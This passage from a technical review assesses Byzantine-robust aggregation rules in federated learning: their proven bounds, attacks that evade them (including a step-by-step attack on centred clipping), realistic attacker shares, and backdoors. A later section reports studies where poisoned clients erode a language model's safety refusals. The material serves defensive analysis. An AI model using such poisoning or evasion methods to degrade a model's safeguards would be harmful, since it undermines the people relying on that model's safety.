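Two years later, Kolluri and Saxena helped develop RandEigen, a faster version of Filtering, described in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025). The server compresses each update with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances, before looking for the direction of greatest variance. For a model with 260,000 parameters, about 1,250 numbers per client are enough. The server stops when removing more updates hardly changes the largest variance, so it no longer needs a threshold based on λ.

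The table shows accuracy with 20% malicious clients using HIDRA. The third task is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

| Task | No attack, plain average | RandEigen | Filtering (chunked) | No-Regret (chunked) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 76.8% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 92.7% | 43.7% | 47.1% | 44.8% |

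The chunked rules did about as badly as the plain average, as one would expect if they removed nothing. RandEigen took two to three seconds per round on the image tasks, compared with 31 to 41 seconds for the chunked rules. The timings for the film reviews look doubtful, because the chunked rules' times under HIDRA match those on MNIST to a hundredth of a second, although the language model has about 500 times as many parameters.

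These results show that RandEigen withstands HIDRA, an attack designed for other rules. Lee and colleagues explain that HIDRA is tuned to a fixed threshold, which RandEigen doesn't have. They assume an attacker who knows everything except the server's random numbers, but they tested no attack tailored to RandEigen, and no one else appears to have published one. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses RandEigen and calls RandEigen's stopping rule a heuristic, which would make the rule a natural target. An attacker could spread outliers over several directions so that removing some of them leaves the largest variance unchanged and the server stops too early. The random projection would make this difficult.

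RandEigen's theorem doesn't cover the tests in the table either, because it requires an attacker fraction below 1/12, or about 8%. One of RandEigen's stopping conditions, meant to protect honest updates, ends the loop when only (1 − 5ε)n updates remain. At ε = 0.2 that number is zero, so the condition has no effect.

Where the theorem does apply, it limits the expected bias to

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · √λ

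RandEigen's proven bound on the bias doesn't depend on the number of parameters, d, but it is large, and it grows as the attacker fraction shrinks. For 100 clients, 8 of them malicious, the bound is about 121√λ. The bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for the trimmed mean in 2023 depends on the total honest variance, which can't exceed 91λ for 92 honest clients. The bias is therefore at most about 7.5√λ, however many parameters the model has. At this attacker fraction, the trimmed mean, supposedly a weak rule, has the tighter proven bound until there are more than about 23,000 honest clients. RandEigen probably performs much better than its bound guarantees, but in that case the evidence for its robustness comes from experiments.

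Another rule, CAF, also works on whole updates and needs no estimate of λ. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan designed it for clients that add noise to protect their privacy (*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, 2025). The server gradually reduces the weight of outlying updates, records the weighted average at each step and returns the average from the step where the maximum variance was smallest. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) bounds CAF's squared bias by a constant times λf/(n − 2f). The bound shrinks with the attacker fraction, as it should, but a developer would still need to know the constant.

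Lee and colleagues also exclude attacks that bias each round only slightly but achieve the attacker's goal over many rounds. A strong bound makes such attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

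## Repaired guarantees and what they still leave open

A limit on the error in each round can't rule out an attack that pushes slightly in the same direction for hundreds of rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule that ignores which client sent which update can fully correct such a push. They also proposed a repair that uses each client's past updates, and proved that training converges with it. In this section, δ is the attacker fraction f/n and σ² is the variance of a whole honest update.

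### Errors without any attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues prove (Theorem I) that, even without malicious clients, there are simple convex problems on which the plain average leads to the best model but the median, the geometric median and Krum don't, however many clients take part.

Suppose an odd number of clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected value is 0, and the mean of the clients' values gets closer to it as more clients join. The median and Krum always return +1 or −1, so adding clients doesn't reduce their error. This error alone wouldn't stop training from converging, because the two values come up equally often and cancel out over many small steps.

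Lopsided noise doesn't cancel out under the median or Krum, as another example shows. Values x ≥ 1 have the density 3/x⁴, so their mean is 1.5, but half of them are below 1.26. Suppose the clients train a one-parameter model to find this mean, and each computes its gradient from one fresh value per round. The plain average leads to 1.5. With many clients, the median settles at about 1.26, where half the gradients push the parameter up and half push it down. Krum would settle at about 1.23 if the server set it to tolerate 20% malicious clients. The trimmed mean isn't part of the theorem, but dropping 20% of the values at each end would also give the wrong answer, about 1.30.

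This doesn't contradict Yin and colleagues' guarantee for the median, which requires bounded skewness. The distribution in the example has no such bound. When skewness is bounded, the error shrinks as each client averages over more data, which produces the extra 1/s term in their rate.

Karimireddy and colleagues also demonstrated the problem on MNIST. They made each digit class half as common as the one before and had 16 honest clients compute each update from a single image. Models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common classes and reached 75% accuracy, the share of those classes in the data. Karimireddy and colleagues add that the older rules may be good enough for standard image tasks with many images per update, because the noise is then close to normally distributed.

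### Why a rule needs a memory

The second theorem (Theorem II) covers every method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the updates among the clients, with a new shuffle in each round. Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean all have this property. For any such method and any number of rounds t, if δn ≥ 4(1 + log t), there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by at least a constant times

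δσ²/μ

where μ measures how steeply the loss curves.

The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose there are 1,000 clients, σ is 1, and the model has one parameter x.

1. All clients are honest. In each round, each client sends μx − 7.75 with a probability of 1/60 and μx otherwise. The updates average μx − 0.129, so the best model is x = 0.129/μ.
2. 900 clients are honest and always send μx, so the best model is x = 0. In each round, the attacker draws a random number, 17 on average, and has that many of the 100 malicious clients send μx − 7.75. The others send μx.

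If the attacker draws from the right distribution, the server receives the same mixture of numbers in both situations. A method that ignores who sent each number must produce the same model in both, and that model is at least 0.065/μ away from the best one in at least one of them. In general, this distance is proportional to σ√δ/μ. The excess loss grows with μ times the squared distance, so it is proportional to δσ²/μ.

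This result is for the worst-case noise with a given variance. If the noise is normally distributed, a constant push can do less lasting damage.

In the first situation, every client sends the unusual value about once in 60 rounds. In the second, 100 clients send it about once in six rounds and the other 900 never do. A server that kept records for each client would soon detect the difference.

### Momentum and centred clipping

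The repair has two parts. First, each honest client sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of its latest gradient g(t):

m(t) = (1 − β) · g(t) + β · m(t−1)

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten gradients, and with β = 0.99, roughly the last hundred. If the noise is independent from round to round, its standard deviation falls to √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) times its original value, which is 23% for β = 0.9 and 7% for β = 0.99. A constant shift in the gradients doesn't shrink when averaged, so it stands out more against the remaining noise.

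Malicious clients don't have to send real momentum, but honest clients' momentum varies less than their gradients, so malicious clients can deviate less without standing out. In the earlier one-parameter model, a constant push b raises the loss by b²/(2μ). If malicious clients can push the combined update by one standard deviation of the honest updates, momentum with β = 0.9 reduces that increase by a factor of 19, and β = 0.99 by a factor of 199. But momentum includes gradients computed on earlier versions of the model, so a larger β requires smaller steps.

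El Mhamdi and colleagues had found in experiments that this kind of averaging weakens attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues added a proof and a new aggregation rule, centred clipping. The server starts from v, its combined update from the previous round, and computes

v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

This rule is the norm clipping described earlier, except that it limits each update's distance from v instead of from zero, so each malicious client can move the result by at most τ/n. It doesn't discard any client, which helps when a few honest clients hold rare data.

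For δ ≤ 0.1, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of centred clipping is at most 4,000·δ·ρ², where ρ² limits the expected squared distance between two honest updates. This holds if the server starts close enough to the honest average or repeats the clipping often enough. With momentum, the squared gradient, averaged over T rounds, is then of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

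This approaches zero as training continues, even with malicious clients, so the floor in Theorem II no longer applies. The proof also doesn't need the variance-to-norm condition in Krum's theorem.

But the constant of 4,000 makes the guarantee weak in practice. With 10% malicious clients, it allows a squared error of up to 800 times the honest variance, compared with 0.84 times in Allouah and colleagues' bound for the trimmed mean. One term of the full convergence bound stays above σ² for the first 8,000 rounds, and cross-device training typically runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise the constants. Their convergence theorem also covers other rules with a bound of the same form, and with the trimmed mean, the same term would drop below σ² after nine rounds.

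They tested the repair against Baruch and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious. Without momentum, accuracy dropped under every robust rule, including centred clipping. With momentum, centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without an attack. They show these results only as curves, but Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, report accuracies from a similar test:

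| Rule | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping (τ = 1) | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| Geometric median | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from momentum, since the trimmed mean does almost as well as centred clipping at β = 0.99. These tests also exceed the 10% limit in the proof for centred clipping.

In another test, Özfatura and colleagues reversed the malicious push in every other round. Training with the trimmed mean then converged normally, which confirms that the attack works because the pushes add up across rounds.

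### Convergence with any honest majority

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* extended the convergence result to any attacker fraction below one half. Its theorem combines momentum with any rule that satisfies

‖output − honest average‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two honest updates)

For i.i.d. data, the expected squared gradient is then of order

√( (σ²/T) · ( 1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f) ) )

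The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a slightly modified Krum all qualify. When clients send momentum, training with any of these rules therefore has a convergence guarantee that doesn't require a variance-to-norm condition.

The guarantee may take many rounds to become useful. With 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, the proven λ is 0.5 for minimum-diameter averaging, about 2.2 for the trimmed mean and the modified Krum, and 5.6 for the median. By these bounds, the median could need about 124 times as many rounds as minimum-diameter averaging to reach the same gradient. But minimum-diameter averaging has to search through the possible groups of honest clients, and there are 53,130 of them in this case and about 5 × 10²⁰ with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious.

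The theorem also requires specific settings. The step size depends on the noise and on the planned number of rounds, and β must approach 1 as the run gets longer. A developer who keeps β at 0.9 can't cite the theorem as proof that the error vanishes. The server must also output the model from a randomly chosen round, whereas a developer would normally release the last or best one.

In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, each with 5 malicious clients, the qualifying rules with β = 0.99 were nearly as accurate under each of the four attacks tested as with no attack. By contrast, setting β to 0.99 made centred clipping perform much better against Baruch and colleagues' attack but much worse against reversed labels.

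### Differences that momentum cannot average out

Momentum averages out noise that changes from round to round. It doesn't remove differences between clients' updates that come from differences in their data, because those persist across rounds. Such persistent differences can arise even with i.i.d. data if each client keeps reusing its own small dataset.

The result is another floor. Let G² be the limit on the honest variance that comes from differences in the clients' data. Allouah and colleagues build on earlier work to show that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of

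(f/n) · G²

however long training runs. A malicious client can behave exactly like an honest client with unusual data, so the server can't know whether to include it. Ignoring constants, 10% malicious clients leave a gradient of about 0.32G.

Allouah and colleagues propose nearest-neighbour mixing to reach this floor. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies an ordinary robust rule.

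In the earlier example, 50 honest clients send −1, 50 send 1, and one malicious client also sends 1, which makes the median and Krum return 1. Mixing replaces each client's value with the average of the 100 values nearest to it, including itself. Every −1 becomes 0 and every 1 becomes 0.02, so both rules return 0.02, close to the honest average of 0.

If a rule limits the squared error to κ times the honest variance, mixing changes that factor to at most

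(8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

For a fixed κ, this shrinks in proportion to the attacker fraction, which matches the floor up to a constant. But the constant is large enough that, with 100 clients, mixing improves the proven bounds for the adapted Krum and the median only if at most nine clients are malicious. It never improves the proven bound for the trimmed mean.

The experiments are more encouraging than these bounds. Allouah and colleagues trained with momentum on very heterogeneous MNIST data, using 17 clients, 4 of them malicious. They also tested bucketing, an earlier method that averages updates in random groups before aggregation. The table shows the lowest accuracy across five attacks, based on the best model from each run. Without an attack, accuracy was 98.0%.

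| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

For Krum in this test, the proven κ rises from 8.7 without mixing to 23.8 with it, so the theorem doesn't explain the improvement. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analyzing the average case instead of the worst case might explain the trimmed mean's gain. Even the best combination lost 19 points under the worst attack, though some of that loss may be unavoidable when the data differ so much.

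More recent results tighten parts of this guarantee. Bareilles and colleagues' 2026 bound for MultiKrum can replace κ in the mixing formula. With 5 of 100 clients malicious, the formula then gives 1.2 for MultiKrum, compared with 3.1 for Krum.

The 2026 bound for CAF uses the largest variance in any one direction, which for 90 honest clients can be up to 89 times smaller than the total variance. This gain disappears if the clients fall into two opposing groups, because all the variance is then in one direction.

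### An attack on centred clipping

Centred clipping measures distances from the previous combined update v, and the clients can work out v. The server sends them every new model, so an attacker who knows the step size can calculate v from the last two. Özfatura and colleagues turned this into an attack:

1. The attacker takes a vector with 1 in every entry and removes the part that points along a reference vector, a mixture of 90% v and 10% the current honest average.
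2. It scales the remainder to length 1.
3. Every malicious client sends v plus the result.

These updates are at a distance of 1 from v, so a clipping radius of τ = 1 leaves them unchanged. Momentum makes v change slowly, so the push has nearly the same direction in every round. A check on direction wouldn't help either. In one measurement with β = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the malicious updates were more closely aligned with v (a cosine of 0.77) than the honest average was (0.2).

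A simple calculation shows why momentum isn't enough. Suppose the honest updates all equal a fixed vector m and lie within the clipping radius. If malicious clients keep adding the same vector p to v, then

v(t+1) = v(t) + (1 − δ) · (m − v(t)) + δ · p

and v settles at m + p · δ/(1 − δ). With p of length 1 and 20% malicious clients, the combined update is off by 0.25 in every round, however little noise there is. To reduce this error, the server must use a smaller radius.

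Özfatura and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with i.i.d. data, 25 clients and τ = 1. The table compares centred clipping's accuracy under Baruch and colleagues' attack and under the new one:

| Malicious clients | Baruch, β = 0.9 | New attack, β = 0.9 | Baruch, β = 0.99 | New attack, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7% | 85.4% | 86.7% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 80.0% | 86.8% | 79.6% |
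| 5 | 80.1% | 46.2% | 84.6% | 48.9% |

The proof covers the attacker fractions in the first two rows, where the new attack lowers accuracy by about two to eight points more than the old one. The large losses occur at an attacker fraction of 20%, outside the proven range. With heterogeneous data, which the proof doesn't cover either, two malicious clients were enough to reduce accuracy to 63.0% at β = 0.9.

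The choice of radius may make centred clipping look weaker than it is. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce the radius τ in proportion to 1 − β when clients use this form of momentum, whereas Özfatura and colleagues report the same two radii for every β. With five malicious clients and β = 0.99, accuracy was 64.8% with the smaller radius of 0.1 and 48.9% with the larger one. But the problem also affects the trimmed mean, under which the attack reduced accuracy to 65.9% at β = 0.99.

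Özfatura and colleagues propose clipping clients' updates one group at a time and updating the reference point v after each group, so that attackers can't predict it. This worked well against their own attack. The evidence comes from experiments with attacks that weren't designed for the new rule, much like the early evidence for centred clipping.

### Attackers who change identity

The repairs assume that the same clients are malicious throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the malicious group can change every round, Theorem II's floor applies to all algorithms, including those with memory. In the example with 1,000 clients, a new random group could send the unusual value each round. Every client would then send it about once in 60 rounds in both situations, and the server could no longer detect the attack from records of past updates.

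Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that servers register all participants in advance. Registration prevents an attacker from inventing new identities, but the attacker can still infect different registered devices over time.

Momentum also needs clients that return often. When Google trained its older Japanese keyboard model, the average device took part only about 2.3 times, which is too few for momentum with β = 0.9, since it averages over about ten gradients. The method suits a data centre or a fixed group of hospitals better.

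### Which objections the theorems now answer

The new theorems answer two of the earlier objections, provided that the data are i.i.d., clients draw fresh samples in each round and the malicious group stays the same. Small pushes no longer leave a permanent error, because the variance that hides them shrinks as β approaches 1. Noise near a minimum no longer invalidates the guarantee either, so Xie and colleagues' point about shrinking gradients is much weaker. An individual step can still go in the wrong direction, but the average squared gradient approaches zero.

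The repaired guarantees only partly address Fang and colleagues' objection to hidden constants. The constants are now explicit, but some are so large that the bounds guarantee little for a run of realistic length. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* concedes that training could also get stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall.

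The objection holds for heterogeneous data, where some error is provably unavoidable in the worst case. A developer would need to show that the remaining error is acceptable for the model in question.

The repairs don't address backdoors, and convergence results don't rule them out. Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors "orthogonal" to the attacks they study and describe them as an open challenge.

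## How far the attack results carry over to deployed systems

Most of the untargeted attacks succeeded in small simulations with many malicious clients. Fang and colleagues made 20% of the clients malicious, and Xie and colleagues up to 48%. The models were mostly small image classifiers, and every client usually took part in every round. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that conclusions from such tests don't apply to deployed systems. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had designed the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, and their two coauthors worked at Google Research. The group therefore knew both the attacks and a large deployment well, although Google had an interest in the answer.

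The paper covers only untargeted poisoning. It contrasts the settings of earlier tests with the ranges it considers realistic:

| | Earlier tests | Realistic range |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion devices, or 2 to 100 organisations |
| Clients per round | all | a small fraction of the devices, or all the organisations |
| Malicious clients | 20% to 50% | up to 0.1% or 0.01% of devices, depending on the attacker's access |
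| Poisoned examples per malicious client | about as many as an honest client holds | up to 100 times as many |

### How many phones an attacker could control

The two limits on malicious devices correspond to two kinds of attacker. An update-level attacker breaks into the device and can send any update. A data-only attacker feeds false data to the normal training program, which computes the update. Breaking into devices is harder, so Shejwalkar and colleagues put the limit at 0.01% for update-level attackers and 0.1% for data-only attackers. These figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, including a Google workshop, not from measurements of real attacks.

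Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that compromising a large share of a deployed system's devices would be expensive. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker who wanted 25% of them would need 250 million phones. At their estimate of about $25 per phone, that would cost about $6.25 billion. The attacker would also have to avoid malware detection and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

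This argument is convincing for a billion phones but less so for smaller populations, because the cost depends on the number of devices, not the percentage. In a population of a million, 1% is 10,000 phones, or $250,000 at the same price. In one of the paper's simulations, with 34,000 clients, 20% would cost $170,000. The estimate assumes that the operator can keep out fake clients. If one computer could pose as thousands of phones, the price per phone would no longer limit the attacker.

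In Google's newer keyboard system, phones upload data instead of model updates, so attackers among the phone users can presumably manipulate only their data. The higher limit of 0.1% therefore applies.

### What random selection changes

Suppose 0.1% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 100 clients per round. The probability that a round contains no malicious client is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

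In a run of 1,000 rounds, about 905 therefore have no malicious client, about 90 have one, and about 5 have more than one. Even Bulyan, which tolerates the fewest malicious clients of the main rules, allows 24 out of 100, so the attacker fraction would practically always stay within the theorems' limits.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of large systems to this selection process. But the number of rounds without attackers depends on how many clients take part in each round. With 6,500 clients per round, as in Google's older Japanese keyboard system, if 0.1% of clients were malicious, an average round would include six or seven of them, and only about one round in 700 would have none.

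The small share of malicious clients limits the attack more than the rounds in which none are sampled. Suppose 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server clips updates to length B. With 100 clients per round, a malicious client appears about once every ten rounds and can move the average by B/100, or about B/1,000 per round on average. With 6,500 clients per round, the malicious clients can still move it by about B/1,000 per round. An attacker with 20% of the clients could move it 200 times as far, which is a good reason not to assume that the earlier accuracy losses would carry over to a large population of phones.

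### Tests with small attacker shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federated training on three tasks with heterogeneous data: recognising handwritten characters (FEMNIST, 34,000 clients, 50 per round), classifying photographs (CIFAR-10, 1,000 clients, 25 per round) and sorting shopping records into 100 classes (Purchase, 5,000 clients, 25 per round). Training lasted 500 to 1,000 rounds.

The data-only attacker gave each malicious client up to 50,000 mislabelled examples, far more than the 100-fold limit above would allow. The update-level attacker trained the model to make more mistakes and then scaled the update to get past the server's rule. With plain averaging, the highest accuracies during training were:

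| Task | No attack | 0.1% data-only attackers | 0.01% update-level attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice. This is hard to reconcile with losses of nine or ten points from one malicious client in 10,000, since they argue that a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a production system. The paper is also inconsistent about FEMNIST. The figures in its introduction match the table, but its results section gives losses of about 5 points from data-only attackers and 2 from update-level attackers.

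A more serious problem is that the measure records the best accuracy reached during the run. Against plain averaging, the update-level attacker multiplies its update by a number such as 10²⁰, and Shejwalkar and colleagues write that the model stops learning once the server selects a single malicious client. On FEMNIST, with 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 clients selected per round, the server would first select a malicious client after about 200 rounds on average, and about 92% of 500-round runs would include at least one malicious update. The accuracy in the table is therefore probably what the model reached before the first malicious update. An operator could keep that model only by testing each version and restoring an earlier one.

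The smallest malicious share, 0.01%, is also too small for the smaller populations. It amounts to a tenth of a client in a population of 1,000, so the CIFAR-10 simulation must have approximated it, perhaps by making a client malicious only in occasional rounds.

### Simple defences against a loss of accuracy

The results for servers with a defence are stronger. At the same attacker shares, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point under norm clipping, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean on all three tasks. The loss stayed below one point in most settings even with 1% malicious clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a 5,000-round test with 0.1% update-level attackers to see whether small pushes would add up. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean withstood the attack, and accuracy under norm clipping fell by less than five points.

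Norm clipping did about as well as the rules with robustness theorems, and with 10% malicious clients it did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST. It also takes less computation than MultiKrum, which compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 clients.

Some rules with proven guarantees reduce accuracy more than the attacks do. On CIFAR-10 with no attacker, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, while plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean reached 86.6%. CRFL, which certifies individual predictions, reached 64.1%.

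Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting how many examples each client can use, as a defense against attackers who can only poison their clients' training data. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 1% malicious clients, the attack had little effect even under plain averaging when each malicious client held 1,000 times as many examples as an honest one. The client's software would have to enforce the limit, because the server can't see the data, and an attacker who controls the updates that clients send could ignore it.

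### Federations of a few organisations

The argument about phones doesn't apply to a group of hospitals or banks. One malicious member is 20% of a five-member federation, the same share as in Fang and colleagues' main tests. All members take part in every round, so random selection gives no protection either. The limits on attacker numbers also become restrictive, because tolerating one malicious member requires at least three members for the median, five for Krum and seven for Bulyan.

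Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that update-level attacks are unlikely when the clients are organisations such as banks, because these organisations have contracts with one another and use professionally maintained software. An attacker would have to stay inside a bank's systems throughout training, and an organisation that cheated would risk legal action. These are sensible reasons to expect fewer attacks, but Shejwalkar and colleagues don't estimate how likely an attack is. They also describe competing banks as clients that don't trust one another.

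The paper's experiment with organisations covers a narrower threat. It simulated 50 honest organisations that trained on data from their users, some of whom submitted poisoned data. The poisoned data had no effect even under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread out or concentrated in a few organisations. But one fully poisoned organisation is only 2% of a federation of 50, and no organisation in the experiment sent false updates.

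### Backdoors need fewer clients

The realistic limits also leave room for backdoors. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, controlling eight of about 80,000 clients was enough for 50% backdoor accuracy under plain averaging. That is about 0.01% of clients, the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues set for update-level attackers. In their appendix, they acknowledge that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite current defences, while the same technique hardly affects general accuracy even without a defence.

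There is less evidence about servers with defences when the share of malicious clients is this small. Zhu and colleagues' SPA attack got past MultiKrum with one malicious client in 100, a share 100 times the update-level limit. An attacker with a smaller share would take part less often, so success would depend on whether the backdoor survives the rounds in between. The Neurotoxin attack tries to make backdoors last by changing only parameters that honest clients rarely update.

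### Can false data do the work of a false update?

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, challenge the idea that data-only attackers are much weaker. They study personalised federated learning, in which each client n has its own model θₙ and all clients share a model ρ. Training minimises

Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ)

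where Lₙ is the error on client n's data Dₙ and R is a penalty that keeps the client's model close to the shared one.

Suppose ten honest clients have plenty of data that fit a one-parameter model with θ = 0, and R is the squared distance between a client model θₙ and the shared model ρ. With one attacker, the shared model is the average of 11 client models, so the attacker needs a client model of 11 to make that average 1. It can send the gradients that such a model would produce, or it can make up many examples that fit θ = 11 and train on them honestly. Either way, the shared model ends up at about 1.

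The theorem generalises this. If an attacker can steer the shared model to some target with false gradients, a dataset exists that brings the model as close to that target as the attacker likes, and vice versa. It has three main conditions:

1. Every client's loss is convex, and the step size is constant.
2. The attacker's gradients converge to a fixed value.
3. A client with enough data gets a model arbitrarily close to the one that generated its data, whatever the other clients submit.

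Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression can meet the third condition. Deep neural networks generally don't, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. The theory can still apply if the clients train only the last layer of a network and the attacker can create inputs with any internal representation it needs.

*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the two kinds of attack as equivalent without mentioning these conditions. The theorem also assumes that the server adds up the clients' gradients, so it doesn't show that false data can defeat Krum or the median. It also doesn't contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues' observation that false data can't produce every possible update, because it concerns the final model rather than what the client sends in each round.

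Whether the attack is practical also depends on how many false examples it needs. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that one example is enough, but its values must be so extreme that a simple check could catch it. With ordinary-sized values, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of clients. Ignoring constant factors, the attack needs about 100 examples against ten organisations and a trillion against a million phones, so the result is a much stronger warning for small federations.

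In an experiment on MNIST, one attacker faced ten honest clients with 6,000 images each and tried to make the model read every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on. The attacker succeeded by sending false gradients when the penalty was the squared distance, but failed when it was the distance itself, which limits the length of each client's gradient much as clipping does. Under the squared penalty, the attacker could also succeed by supplying only data, using just 2,000 artificial examples.

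### What happens at larger attacker shares

For small federations, tests with many malicious clients are still relevant. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues compares defences under the same conditions, with every client taking part in every round. The table averages the results over i.i.d. and heterogeneous data and over two training methods, with one or several local steps per round. Without an attack, average accuracy was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

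| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| MultiKrum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
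| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

These results partly support the case for simple defences. Norm clipping preserved more accuracy than Krum, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, but it hardly reduced the success of targeted attacks, most of which were backdoors. Krum and MultiKrum did much better against targeted attacks. FLTrust had the best accuracy, but it compares clients' updates with one that the server computes from its own clean data, which many operators may not have.

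Realistic conditions can help either the attacker or the defender. On MNIST with one local step per round, heterogeneous data lowered accuracy under untargeted attacks from 91.9% to 52.3% with the median and from 82.6% to 61.8% with norm clipping. Taking several local steps per round, which is common in federated learning, helped the defender in some cases. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, it raised MultiKrum's accuracy from 46.0% to 71.5%, although the length of training also differed.

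Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50 on MNIST. Accuracy under Fang and colleagues' attack fell by 31 points over that range, but the success of the edge-case backdoor changed little. Keeping the share of malicious clients small may therefore do less to prevent backdoors than to prevent a general loss of accuracy. The benchmark doesn't show whether this holds for phones, because its smallest share, 10%, is 100 times the 0.1% limit.

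### Language models

Two papers from 2026 extend the tests to language models. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by having clients train small add-on matrices instead of the whole model. Honest clients used ordinary chatbot conversations, and malicious clients used harmful ones. The paper measured safety by how often a classifier judged the model's answers to harmful requests to be safe.

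With honest conversations from a collection called LMSYS-Chat, the safety score was 75.8% without an attack. It fell to 20.8% with 20% malicious clients and to 7.7% with 50%. The next table shows the scores with 30% malicious clients, for LMSYS-Chat and a second collection, WildChat:

| Defence | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain average | 75.8% | 53.9% |
| Plain average | 14.8% | 7.9% |
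| MultiKrum | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| FLAME | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Safe-FedLLM (one version) | 77.1% | 51.4% |

The established aggregation rules barely helped, even though the attackers needed only false training data. One likely reason is that ordinary conversations contain few harmful requests, so honest training does little to restore the model's refusals. A general test of answer quality wouldn't have revealed the problem on LMSYS-Chat, where the score rose from 2.72 to 3.18 under attack.

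Safe-FedLLM detects malicious updates with a classifier trained on labelled examples before federated training began. Its strong scores may not hold against attackers whose data or methods differ from those in the examples.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that looks for unusual changes in a language model's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal values. Li and colleagues trained models from scratch with 200 clients, up to 40% of whom replaced the correct words in their training data with wrong ones. At 40%, models trained with the defence predicted words better than those trained with six other methods. However, the paper excludes fake clients and attackers who deliberately imitate honest changes in those layers.

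In both papers, attackers control a share of clients that is plausible when the clients are a handful of organisations but far above the estimates for phones. The papers don't show whether attackers controlling 0.1% of clients could make a widely used language model unsafe.

### Evidence from production systems

The attack results in all these papers come from simulations, not from documented attacks on production systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues used public datasets because the data in real federated systems are proprietary. They point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that 85% was possible, so a successful attack could go unnoticed. A lack of reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence of security.

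According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use when they wrote their paper in 2021. Experience with production systems up to then therefore can't show how well Krum, the median or the trimmed mean would protect such systems.

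## How an assurance argument should discount an aggregation guarantee

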